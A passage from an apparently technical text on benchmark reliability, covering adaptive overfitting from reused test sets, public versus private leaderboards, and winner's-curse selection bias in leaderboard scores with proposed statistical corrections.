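Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise with language in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, because image recognition might have been a special case. In SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a model must pick out the words in a Wikipedia passage that answer a question. The F1 score measures how much those words overlap with a human's answer. Between 2016 and 2020, the best score rose to more than 40 points above the first published baseline.

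The team chose 48 new articles from the same list of 10,000 that SQuAD's makers had used, in the versions online around the dataset's release in June 2016. They paid crowd workers to write questions with the same interface and instructions, and ended up with 7,938 questions. They made three more test sets the same way from New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. SQuAD's leaderboard had required researchers to upload their programs, so the team could run more than 100 of them, old and new, as submitted.

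| Source of new passages | Average fall in F1, models | Average fall in F1, humans | Slope of new score against old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | about 1.5 | not measured against a fall | 0.92 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

The human column shows how much lower the team's own members scored on each source than on Wikipedia passages, so it has no figure for Wikipedia. They answered about 1,000 questions from each source.

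On the new Wikipedia questions, 95% of the models scored within 2.7 points of their original result. The points lie almost exactly on a straight line, with no flattening at the top, and Miller and colleagues conclude there is no evidence of adaptive overfitting. The slope of 0.92 still matters because this is the only one of the four new sets that uses the original source. At that slope, a 40-point gain on the old test becomes about 37 points on the new one. Mild overfitting could cause the difference, as could small changes in how the workers wrote their questions.

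Scores changed far more on the other three sets. Models lost 14 points on Reddit posts and 17 on Amazon reviews, while the humans lost about three. As with the images, the better models lost fewer points, so the slopes are above 1.

These models trained on SQuAD's published training questions, and the official test questions stayed secret. The SQuAD result is therefore evidence about years of tuning against a hidden test, but not about test questions leaking into training data.

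### Public and private leaderboards

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, divides its test data into two parts. During a contest, entrants see their scores on one part on the public leaderboard. The final ranking, called the private leaderboard, uses the other part and stays hidden until the end. Because the organisers set both parts aside in advance, nobody has to recreate the original data collection years later to get a second test set.

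Roelofs, a co-author of both of Recht's papers, and colleagues compared the two kinds of score in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). Miller and colleagues report that the study found little to no evidence of adaptive overfitting across many classification contests, but that these contests were smaller than the famous benchmarks and did not face years of intense competition.

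Results from single contests are more mixed. In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a contest on rating photographs, with 3,600 public test examples and 8,400 private ones. The 50 leading submissions did slightly worse on the public examples than on the private ones, the opposite of what overfitting to the public examples would produce. Blum and Hardt attribute this to the public part happening to contain more hard examples. But they had picked the 50 by private score, which favours submissions that were lucky on the private part.

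*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), however, reports overfitting in a contest on detecting the Higgs boson in particle-physics data. The team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private one. It had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and the resulting peak in that score did not appear in the private data. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests, also found that submissions sometimes overfit the public leaderboard, so it grades agents against the private one.

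*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a history of the platform, plots submission scores over whole contests and finds that public and private scores generally move in parallel, with considerable variance. A contest's leader can lose first place while the overall trend in scores stays much the same.

Small private test sets add their own noise. *MS MARCO* (2021), a benchmark for search engines, tested every entrant on 45 extra queries as well as the 5,793 on the public leaderboard, then randomly resampled the queries 1,000 times to check how stable the ranking was. On the extra queries, scored with the same kind of relevance labels as the public set, the public leader ranked third or fourth on average, depending on the scoring rule. With only 45 queries, its rank also varied widely between samples, so the drop from first place is weak evidence of overfitting.

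### Tuning on the test set deliberately

Rebuilt tests reflect whatever tuning researchers happened to do. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) did the tuning themselves to measure its effect. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks: CIFAR-10, a simplified relative of MNIST and three language tasks from the GLUE collection. For the language tasks, they fine-tuned existing models with 12 million to 142 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

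In each run they trained 30 models, each with a random combination of settings, such as how fast the model learns. They then picked the best model in two ways, once by its score on separate validation data, as textbooks recommend, and once by its score on the test set. The difference between the two chosen models' test scores is how much tuning on the test set inflates the score.

The inflation was statistically significant on every benchmark, and on some of them three combinations of settings were enough to produce it. But it was small, and for 20 of the 24 pairings of model design and benchmark in the main results, it was less than the variation between repeated runs. On CIFAR-10, both methods led to the same score in 48% of runs, almost always because they had picked the same model. On MRPC, a paraphrase-recognition task, the scores matched in only 13% of runs, and the inflation slightly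 exceeded the run-to-run variation for four of the eight designs.

The ranking barely changed when every design had the same chance to tune on the test set, but when only some had that chance, the comparison favoured them.

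## Why reused test sets kept their rankings, and what a ranking cannot show

The rebuilt test sets showed much less overfitting than statistical theory allows. The theory describes how large the gap between a model's test score and its true accuracy can become after people reuse a test many times. The possible size of that gap depends on whether earlier scores influenced later models.

Suppose a team fixes k models before it sees any score, and tests them all on the same n questions. The largest error among the k scores then grows in proportion to

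√(log k ÷ n)

Going from 100 models to 10,000 only doubles log k, so the error rises by about 40%. If the team can adapt each model to the scores of the ones before it, the worst case grows in proportion to

√(k ÷ n)

and the same step from 100 to 10,000 models multiplies the error by ten.

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* explains the difference by counting the models that a team might end up testing. A test of n questions has n + 1 possible scores, and the team may try something different after each one, so there are about (n + 1)^k possible routes through k rounds of testing. The formula for fixed models still works if it covers every model on every route, but its logarithm becomes k × log(n + 1) instead of log k. For 100 models and 10,000 questions, the logarithm rises from 4.6 to 921, which makes the possible error 14 times larger.

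The textbook also gives a method that does this much damage. An entrant who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 sets of random answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, discards those that score 50% or less, and lets the rest vote on each question. Each remaining set scores about 50.4% on this test, and a majority vote of 500 such sets scores 57%. On new questions, the vote would still be right half the time.

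| Random answer sets submitted | Score of the best single set | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 52.3% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 71.4% | 50% |

Researchers have published hundreds of results on ImageNet and probably run thousands of unpublished trials. If this work had overfit the test set as effectively as the voting recipe does, the benchmark would have become useless.

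### Why the damage stayed small

Part of the explanation is that models tend to make the same mistakes. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, took 66 ImageNet classifiers and checked how often each pair was right or wrong on the same images. Two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ that made unrelated mistakes would agree in this sense on a share of images equal to

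p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

This averages 62% over the 2,145 pairs, but the actual average was 85%. All 66 models got the same 28% of the images right and the same 5% wrong.

Similarity between models limits overfitting. If a test set overstates one model's accuracy, it overstates the accuracy of near-copies by almost as much, so testing 100 near-copies gives far fewer chances of an unusually lucky score than testing 100 unrelated models. Mania and colleagues calculated how many fixed models a team could score on ImageNet's 50,000 images while keeping every score within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy, with 95% probability. The standard formula gives 257,397 models, and allowing for the measured similarity raises that about fourfold. Assuming also that the models make unrelated mistakes on every image that isn't easy for all of them raises the number to about 100 million. Real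 models don't quite satisfy this assumption, though the paper argues that the true number is probably higher still.

These figures apply to models fixed in advance. For models adapted to earlier test results, the paper's proof requires every model the process could have produced to fall into a limited number of groups of similar models, which is hard to check. The closest evidence comes from an automated search for CIFAR-10 designs that used earlier scores to choose what to try next. Twenty designs picked at random from that search agreed on 97.5% of images, compared with about 94% if their mistakes were unrelated.

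Mania and colleagues also point out that better models tend to be more similar to each other, so overfitting may become harder as a field advances. Scores would then become less inflated over the years, making progress look slightly slower than it was, the opposite of what critics expect. The paper does not determine whether models outside image classification are equally similar.

The number of possible answers also matters. On a yes-or-no question, finding out that an answer is wrong reveals the right one. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, it rules out one of a thousand. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that with m categories the worst-case error falls to roughly

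√(k ÷ (m × n))

as long as k is below about n/m. The same amount of overfitting then takes about m times as many scores.

Feldman and colleagues also tried to overfit ImageNet on purpose. Their best attack started from an ordinary model with about 75% accuracy and considered only the model's two most likely categories for each image, which made the task close to a yes-or-no test. After 5,000 scores, the attack had inflated accuracy by about three points. The voting recipe gains seven points on a yes-or-no test with the same ratio of scores to questions. The researchers think a well-meaning researcher is unlikely to carry out such an attack by accident. The protection from having many categories is weaker for a multiple-choice exam with only four options.

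A scoreboard can also be designed to leak less information about the test set. Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* proposes one that announces a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. With a margin of one point, a team can improve at most about 100 times, however often it submits. By the formula in the paper's proof, 10,000 submissions with that margin can reveal at most about 2,200 bits, compared with up to 133,000 for a board that reports every score on a 10,000-question test. When Blum and Hardt attacked both Kaggle's scoreboard and the Ladder, Kaggle's scores quickly became less accurate as submissions increased, while the Ladder's had only a small bias.

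*Patterns, predictions, and actions* argues that ordinary research works a little like the Ladder, because researchers mostly care whether a model beats the record and publish only those that do. The comparison is imperfect because the Ladder hides unimpressive scores from the team that submitted the model, whereas a laboratory that runs a public test itself sees every score and can adapt to it. Publishing only record-beating models also adds selection bias to the published results, though it protects the test set from adaptive overfitting.

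None of this proves that overfitting must be small. The Ladder only guarantees that the error is at most of the order of (log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3). For 10,000 submissions (k) and 50,000 images (n), that is about seven percentage points if the unstated constant is 1. The textbook says that model similarity and the focus on records don't fully explain why overfitting was mild. The work also comes from a small group of researchers. Moritz Hardt co-wrote the textbook and all three papers, and Benjamin Recht, who led the rebuilding of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, co-wrote two of these four works.

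### The Delft experiment

The tuning experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, produced 36,000 models. It ran eight designs 30 times on each of the five benchmarks. Each run drew new training, validation and test data from a common pool and produced 30 models. The inflation in a run is the test score of the model chosen on test data minus that of the model chosen on validation data, so it is never negative.

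The table compares the average inflation with the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same design. MNIST-1D is a simplified variant of MNIST. In the language tasks, a model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) or whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

| Benchmark | Average inflation, by design (points) | Variation between runs (points) | Designs with inflation below the variation | Changes in ranking |
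|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 8 of 8 | none |
| MNIST-1D | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.76 to 2.54 | 8 of 8 | none |
| MRPC | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.21 to 1.41 | 4 of 8 | one pair |
| RTE | 1.26 to 2.81 | 1.75 to 2.73 | 7 of 8 | none |
| CoLA | 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.76 to 0.97 | 8 of 8 | one pair |

The two pairs that swapped places were 0.30 and 0.14 points apart, much less than the variation between runs. The best design stayed first on all five benchmarks.

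The inflation also disappeared on new data. Fregonara and colleagues re-scored their chosen CIFAR-10 models on the 2,000 images that Recht's team had collected. Models chosen on the test set averaged 86.12% accuracy, and those chosen on validation data averaged 86.16%. Trying 100 settings instead of 30 for one design also made little difference.

Comparing the inflation from test set reuse with the variation between runs can understate its effect on a trend line, because the variation averages out over many models and the inflation does not. Like any shared error, the inflation leaves the slope unchanged only if it is the same for every model.

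The team also picked the 30 combinations of settings at random, without looking at earlier scores, so the models were fixed in advance and the experiment doesn't test the theory's worst case. The paper acknowledges that a search that learns from earlier results could overfit more, and that it measured one search rather than years of reuse by many groups. The experiment shows that choosing the best of 30 models on the test set is fairly harmless for these small models, but not why ImageNet's rankings held up through a decade of competition.

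The stable rankings also depend on tuning every design the same way. When the team tuned every design on validation data, the ALBERT model came fourth on MRPC with 84.30%, behind XLNet with 84.78%. Tuning ALBERT alone on the test set would have raised it to 85.65% and third place.

### From the order of models to the rate of progress

Unequal tuning can distort the rate of progress even when it leaves the order alone. DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3-small were the weakest and strongest designs on MRPC, and they can stand in for an old model and a new one:

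| Which model the team tuned on the test set | Old model | New model | Measured gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81.33% | 86.23% | 4.9 |
| Both | 82.71% | 87.22% | 4.5 |
| Only the new one | 81.33% | 87.22% | 5.9 |
| Only the old one | 82.71% | 86.23% | 3.5 |

The new model wins in every row, but its gain varies from 3.5 to 5.9 points. Critics worry about the case in the third row, where developers tune to the test more heavily as the years pass. An analyst who checked only the ranking would miss this problem.

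Equal tuning also slightly changed the gaps between designs. When Fregonara and colleagues plotted the designs' test-tuned scores against their validation-tuned scores, the slopes ranged from 0.91 to 1.02 across five benchmarks and were below 1 on four of them. On RTE, the order stayed the same, but the gap between the best and worst designs shrank from 14.6 points to 13.0 because the worst design gained the most from tuning on the test set.

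Changing a benchmark's scale preserves the order of the models as long as higher scores stay higher, even if the change doubles every gap, halves every gap or squeezes the top half of the scale into a few points. Two rankings can therefore match perfectly at any rate of progress above zero. *EvalBuilder* (2026), which tests whether language models can build benchmarks, handles this by measuring separately whether a generated benchmark ranks models in the same order as the original and whether it keeps the original's scale and the distances between models.

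Two invented histories show how little we can learn from a ranking. In both, developers release 12 models, and the reported score rises by two points each time, from 58% to 80%. In the first history, only two of the 11 apparent improvements are real. The models form three generations of four, with true scores of 61%, 69% and 77%, and every difference within a generation is luck. In the second history, each release truly improves by one point, and overfitting to the test set adds the other, so the inflation grows with each release. Someone then re-scores all 12 models on a new test, where the difference between two models has a standard error of two points.

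| | Two real jumps, the rest luck | Every gain half real |
|---|---|---|
| Reported gain per release (points) | 2 | 2 |
| True gain per release, from a fitted line (points) | 1.8 | 1 |
| Pairs of models in the same order on the new test, on average | 57 of 66 | 60 of 66 |
| Slope of new scores against old | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The new test preserves the order slightly better in the history where half the measured progress is false. Most pairs are several releases apart, and their true gaps are large enough to keep them in order in both histories. In the other history, nine of the 11 claimed improvements are false, but the trend is nearly right.

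The slope of new scores against old distinguishes the two histories. In the first history, the slope is a little below 1 only because luck in the old scores spreads them horizontally, which flattens the line. Studies that rebuilt real test sets measured these slopes and found that gains carried over almost completely on scales that allow for the 100% ceiling. Those slopes support the claim that the image benchmarks measured progress at about the right speed. The preserved rankings, which people quote more often, add very little support.

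Rankings of current language models are also stable, even though small gaps between models are unreliable. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a benchmark of 899 questions, repeatedly re-ranked its top ten models using a random half of the questions. The average rank correlation with the full ranking was 0.89, so about two or three of the 45 pairs of models changed order. The leading model stayed first in 94% of the draws. Yet the benchmark can't reliably separate models less than about two points apart. These results come from a preliminary run and probably overstate the stability, since the full test contains every question in each half.

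Even rankings may be less dependable on benchmarks that combine many tasks. Hardt's essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks because they carry over to new datasets while accuracy figures don't. But he says this stability does not extend to multi-task benchmarks for language models, where adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the leaders. He adds that nobody outside a laboratory knows what its models saw in training, so a worse model may rank higher simply because its training prepared it better for the test. He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it, a version of the Delft condition that all designs get equal treatment.

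### Luck that a new test set leaves in place

Scores on a rebuilt test set still include luck from training, because the same trained models are tested again. Suppose a design averages 90% over many training runs, and its developer happens to get a model that is truly half a point better. That model will average 90.5% across new test sets. A year later, another developer trains an equally good design many times and keeps a model that is one point better than average. Both the old and new tests will show half a point of progress, on average, even though the second design is no better than the first.

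A lucky random seed can matter when gains are small. Fregonara and colleagues cite a 2021 study by David Picard that tried up to 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Most scores were close together, but it was easy to find seeds that did much better or worse than usual.

Detecting luck in training runs requires training the designs again. Hardt's essay describes a comparison that did this. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as possible, and trained the main designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Luck in the original ImageNet runs could not have carried over to the new ones, so this is good evidence that the order was real. As Hardt reports it, the result concerns only the order, so it doesn't show whether the gains between designs were as large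 as the original scores implied.

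## How reporting the best of many results raises the score

Suppose a developer trains the same design many times and publishes only the highest score. Each score may be as likely to be too low as too high, but the published one will usually be too high, because good luck helped make it the highest. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions for oil leases. Every bidder estimates how much oil a site holds, and the highest estimate, which tends to win, is often the largest overestimate. On a leaderboard, test-item luck and answer luck cause the same kind of error.

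### The expected best of n equal models

The effect is easiest to calculate when n models are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard error σ. The best score is below some level x only if all n scores are, so

chance that the best score is below x = Φ((x − true value) ÷ σ)^n

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. With 100 models, each has a 99.38% chance of scoring less than 2.5 standard errors above the true value. The chance that all 100 do so is 0.9938 to the power of 100, or 54%, so the best score is nearly as likely as not to exceed that level. Averaging over all possible outcomes gives

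expected best score = true value + e(n) × σ

where e(n) is the average of the highest of n draws from a standard bell curve. It has no simple formula for large n, but it is easy to compute numerically. The last column below applies it to a test of 500 tasks and a true score of 80%, where σ is 1.8 points.

| Equally good models | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | In points |
|---|---|---|
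| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.8 |

The first few models raise the best score most. Going from one model to ten adds 1.5 standard errors, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.7. The excess grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models, as does the error in the theory of test reuse when a team fixes its models in advance. The excess is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so using four times as many tasks halves it.

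These increases are large compared with the gains between releases. In the earlier example of 20 models over four years, the true gain from one release to the next was 2.1 points. Reporting the best of ten equally capable models on a 500-task test raises the score by more than that.

If 50 developers each publish the best of ten equal attempts, the average published score is still 1.5 standard errors too high.

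### A contest to predict coin flips

In *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, Møllersen and Holsbø (2023) illustrate the problem with a contest that nobody can be good at. Entrants predict 20 flips of a fair coin. Any one of them has a 0.02% chance of getting 18 or more right, which is a score of at least 90%. With 1,000 independent entrants, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0002)^1000 = 0.18

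The most likely winning score is 17 out of 20, so the organisers would typically announce a coin-flip predictor with 85% accuracy. This can happen without any entrant cheating or tuning anything to the test. On 20 new flips, the winner would get 10 right on average.

Møllersen and Holsbø use the contest to separate two quantities that people call the state of the art. One is the best observed score, about 85% here. The other is the expected score of the best model, meaning the average the best entrant would get over all possible tests, which is 50%. They argue that "state of the art" should mean the expected score of the best model, and that the best observed score is a biased estimate of it.

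The gap between the best observed score and the true accuracy is much smaller on a long test. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 equally good classifiers with a true accuracy of 90% are scored on a test of 3,000 examples, and the best observed score averages about 91.7%.

They also attribute the drop in scores that researchers often see on new data to this kind of selection, and call the drop unavoidable. Selection can't be the main reason scores fell 11 to 14 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test. The original test has 50,000 images, so the standard error at 75% accuracy is 0.19 points. The best of 100 independent, equally good models would score only half a point too high on average. The weaker models also lost more than ten points, although nobody had selected them for a lucky score.

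The image benchmarks provide limited evidence about current benchmarks because their test sets were much larger. On a test of 50,000 images, luck could raise the best score only slightly. Many language model tests have between 50 and 500 tasks, so their standard error is 10 to 30 times larger at the same accuracy.

### Why real leaderboards suffer less

Real models are neither independent nor equally good, and both facts shrink the excess. As with test reuse, similar models offer fewer chances of an unusually lucky score. If the errors of any two equally good models have a correlation of ρ, the average excess of the best score becomes

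e(n) × σ × √(1 − ρ)

Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons implies a ρ of 0.5, which multiplies every excess in the table by 0.71. The best score among 100 models would then be 3.2 points too high instead of 4.5.

Similarity does not reduce the inflation from answer luck. Bjarnason and colleagues typically found 1.5 points of variation between runs on SWE-bench Verified. With that much variation, a developer who ran one system ten times and reported the best run would overstate its average score by about 2.3 points.

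Differences in true ability matter because luck can only change the winner when the models are close. For two models, the winner's score exceeds the winner's own true ability by an average of

s × φ(gap ÷ s)

where s is the standard error of the difference between their scores, gap is the true difference in ability, and φ is the height of the bell curve, which is 0.40 at the centre and falls quickly on either side. The formula covers similarity too, because s is smaller when two models tend to fail the same tasks.

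*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two independent models whose true scores are 50.0% and 50.5% on tests of 500 tasks, so s is 3.2 points. The winner's score is on average 1.25 points above its true score, and the worse model wins 43% of the time. If the better model's true score is 60% instead, the average excess falls to 0.008 points. The formula gives an average excess of 0.36 points when the true scores are five points apart.

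In the close case, the average winning score in their simulation was 51.5%. The better model's true score was 50.5%, but the winner's true score averaged 50.3% because the worse model often won. The winning score was on average 1.2 points above the winner's true score, which matters to someone buying that model, and 1.0 point above the better model's, which matters to someone tracking the best ability in the field.

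On a long leaderboard, only the models within a few standard errors of the top have much chance of a lucky win. Xu and colleagues checked 14 benchmarks and found that on six of them, the top ten models (or all of them, if there were fewer) score within three standard errors of each other. Luck alone would spread the scores of ten equally good, independent models that far, since the highest would be about 1.5 standard errors too high and the lowest 1.5 too low. This comparison slightly overstates how similar the leaders are, because when models fail the same tasks, the differences between their scores are less noisy.

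### Correcting the top of a leaderboard

The exact excess depends on how similar and how close the leading models are, which nobody knows in advance. Xu and colleagues estimate it from the results themselves with a bootstrap, a method that treats the tasks in the test as a stand-in for all tasks of that kind and draws new tests from them:

1. Arrange the results in a table with one row for each task and one column for each model.
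2. Draw m rows at random, allowing repeats, where m is the number of tasks N to the power of 0.9. For SWE-bench Verified, m is 268. Each row holds every model's result on that task, which preserves the tendency of models to fail together.
3. Rank the models on this smaller test. Take the leader's score on it and subtract the same model's score on the full test.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
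5. Multiply the average by √(m ÷ N), which is 0.73 here, because a smaller test is noisier and exaggerates the excess.
6. Subtract the result from the score of the model in first place on the real leaderboard.

They do the same for every other position. Near the bottom of a group of equally good models, the correction raises the score instead, because the models there were mostly unlucky.

The draws have to be smaller than the original test because part of every gap on the original leaderboard is luck. With full-size draws, those gaps would count as entirely real, so the original leaders would win too often and the estimated excess would be too small. Smaller draws add enough noise to reshuffle nearly equal models. In a simulation that imitated SWE-bench Verified but had known true abilities, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high. Correcting with full-size draws left an error of 0.46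 points, and correcting with smaller draws left 0.21.

The table shows eight of the 14 benchmarks. An entry is a model plus its agent software, if any. Tau2-Bench simulates customer service, and an AI judge grades the answers in AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Points to subtract | Entries in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 | 19 |
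| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 2.20 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 1.50 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 0.54 | 3 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 0.18 | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 | 2 |

The adjustments range from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and seven of the 14 are larger than one point. The two largest are for tests with only 50 tasks. The telecom and retail tests have the same number of tasks and entries, but the telecom leader is far enough ahead to keep first place in 94% of the draws, so its adjustment is very small.

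On SWE-bench Verified, two entries tie for the lead at 79.2%. The estimated excess is 1.12 points for first place and less for second, so the paper subtracts the average, 0.90 points, from both scores, lowering them to 78.3%. This correction is slightly larger than the median margin by which new entries took the lead in 2025.

By the general formula, the top score would be about 4.9 points too high if all 173 entries were equally good and independent. Similarity between the entries and real gaps in their quality reduce the estimate to 1.12 points, roughly what two equally good, independent entries would produce.

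### How firm the ranking and the correction are

The draws also show how uncertain the order is. The two SWE-bench Verified leaders finish first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third-place entry finishes first in 26.4%. For each entry, Xu and colleagues record the range of positions covering the middle 80% of its finishes across the draws. Starting from the top, they add entries to the leading tier as long as all the ranges in it share at least one position. Thirteen of the 173 entries qualify, and all 13 ranges include sixth place.

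The size of the tier depends heavily on the method. It grows from 13 entries to 29 with 99% ranges instead of 80%. The 500 tasks come from only 12 software projects, and a model that handles one project badly may fail many of its tasks together. When the researchers allowed for this by treating each project's tasks as a group, the tier shrank to four entries, but the estimated excess for first place barely changed, from 1.12 points to 1.16.

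The excess is more sensitive to the size of the draws. The researchers recalculated it with m set to N raised to powers between 0.4 and 0.9, and the power they had chosen in advance, 0.9, gave the smallest adjustment on every benchmark. For first place on SWE-bench Verified, the estimated excess reached 1.91 points. Very small draws can blur real gaps and make the adjustment too large, so the higher estimates aren't necessarily more accurate.

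Xu and colleagues also tested the correction on tasks not used in the ranking. They randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half, ranked the models on one half and scored the chosen models on the other, repeating this 200 times per benchmark. Across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score on the first half was too high by an average of 2.38 points. The correction reduced the average error to 0.73 points. For second to fifth place, it removed about half of the error.

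The correction worked better on some benchmarks than on others. On SWE-bench Verified, it cut the error for first place from 1.96 to 0.18 points. On LiveBench's instruction-following test, the error fell only from 7.83 to 3.22. On the airline test, the correction overshot, turning an excess of 4.35 points into a shortfall of 1.59. These errors are larger than the adjustments in the table because each half has only half the tasks, which makes the excess about 1.4 times as large. The correction appears sound on average, but it can be off by a point or more on a small test.

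The method can also subtract too much from a leader that is truly far ahead. In the example with a ten-point gap between two models, the winner's score needs almost no correction, but the method subtracts 0.18 points on average.

Longer tests reduce the excess in the top score. From the SWE-bench Verified estimate, the researchers calculate that it would take about 2,500 tasks to reduce the expected excess for first place to half a point, and about 63,000 to reduce it to a tenth of a point. This assumes that the same kind of models compete on the same kind of tasks.

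These figures measure only test-item luck. The researchers used stored results, with one fixed set of answers from each entry, so the method can't estimate how much the ranking would change if the models answered again. It also doesn't account for tasks that leaked into training data, systems that developers tuned to the test, or results that never reached the leaderboard. If a team ran its system ten times and submitted the best run, the method would count one entry and remove almost none of the extra 2.3 points from the earlier example. The 0.90 points on SWE-bench Verified therefore estimate only one part of the selection bias, and the total could be larger.

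### Choosing the best set-up for one model

The winner's curse can also arise within a single entry, because developers often try many prompts or software set-ups around the same model and report the best score. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this adaptive benchmarking in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They distinguish the chosen set-up's performance on the questions used to choose it from the performance of the whole procedure on new questions. That procedure includes both searching for a set-up with a given budget and using the one found.

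One of their simulations compares two teams whose set-ups are all equally good, with a true score of about 59.6% on a test of 500 questions of varying difficulty. One team tries between three and 50 set-ups and reports the best score, while the other always tries three.

| Set-ups tried | Average excess in the simulation (points) | Excess from the formula (points) | How often the team beats its rival |
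|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 48% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 62% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 76% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 86% |
| 50 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 94% |

The formula column gives e(n) × σ × √(1 − ρ), where ρ is 0.23 because of the spread of difficulty in the simulated questions. Its values closely match the simulation. A team that reports its best score from 50 set-ups almost always beats an equally good team that reports its best from three, by about 2.5 points on average.

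Zhang and colleagues propose a correction called SIREN, which uses separate questions to choose a set-up and to measure its score. After the search ends, the developer fixes the shortlist of set-ups and takes a fresh pool of questions. SIREN splits the pool randomly in half. It uses one half to weight the set-ups, giving more weight to those with better scores, and the other half to measure the weighted average score. It averages the results over ten random splits. To get error bars, it randomly varies how much each question counts, which is much faster than repeating the whole calculation on new samples of questions.

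In the simulation with equally good set-ups, SIREN's average error was at most 0.3 points. SIREN uses weights because picking a single winner in each split makes the error bars unreliable when two set-ups are nearly tied. In another simulation, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so in as few as 89.8% of trials with a single winner, and in 93.7% to 96.0% with weights.

They then tried both ways of reporting on real models. They tested 11 open models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, using two automatic methods of searching for better prompts and four search budgets, for 176 combinations in all. The winning set-up's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value, depending on the subject and search method.

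The winner's curse probably accounts for less than half of that difference. The reference value is the expected score of SIREN's weighted choice, and the weights in these experiments were nearly equal. A set-up that scores 35% gets only about 5% more weight than one that scores 30%. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average score, and the best set-up can really be better than average.

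In a separate analysis that compared each method with its own target on new questions, the winner's score was about as accurate as SIREN's corrected estimate. The winner's score was off by an average of 0.22 points and SIREN's estimate by 0.24. Both correctly identified whether the tuned system beat the untuned one in 165 of the 176 cases.

The simulation probably shows a larger bias than the experiments because all its set-ups are equally good, so luck alone decides the winner. Real prompts differ in quality, and a model often gets the same questions right whichever prompt it uses. The experiments also searched for prompts on one set of questions and scored the shortlist on a different set, so only the final choice from the shortlist could inflate the score. The bias could be larger if a developer reports scores on the same questions that guided the whole search. SIREN's guarantees apply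 only after the search is over and the shortlist is fixed, and Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended searches to future work.

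## When selection changes the measured rate of progress

A constant selection bias drops out of the slope just as a shared error does. If every developer always reports the best of ten attempts, each with two points of noise, the whole trend line lies about 3.1 points too high but still rises at the right speed. Selection distorts the rate only when the bias changes over time:

error in the yearly rate = (bias at the end − bias at the start) ÷ years between them

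Critics therefore need to show that the inflation grew enough to matter next to the true gains. The table calculates this for several four-year periods. Each attempt has two points of noise, except in the last row, where longer tests halve the noise by the end of the period.

| Reported at the start | Reported four years later | Change in bias (points) | Measured rate if the true rate is 10 points a year | Measured rate if the true rate is 1 |
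|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | Best of 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Only attempt | Best of 10 | +3.1 | 10.77 | 1.77 |
| Only attempt | Best of 100 | +5.0 | 11.25 | 2.25 |
| Best of 10 | Best of 100 | +1.9 | 10.48 | 1.48 |
| Best of 10 | Only attempt | −3.1 | 9.23 | 0.23 |
| Best of 10 | Best of 10, half the noise | −1.5 | 9.62 | 0.62 |

Going from one attempt to 100 adds 5.0 points without any improvement in the models, or 1.25 points a year over four years. If the true gain is 10 points a year, this raises the measured rate by an eighth. If the true gain is one point a year, the measured rate more than doubles. The same change in reporting habits can therefore distort the trend much more on a benchmark where progress is slow.

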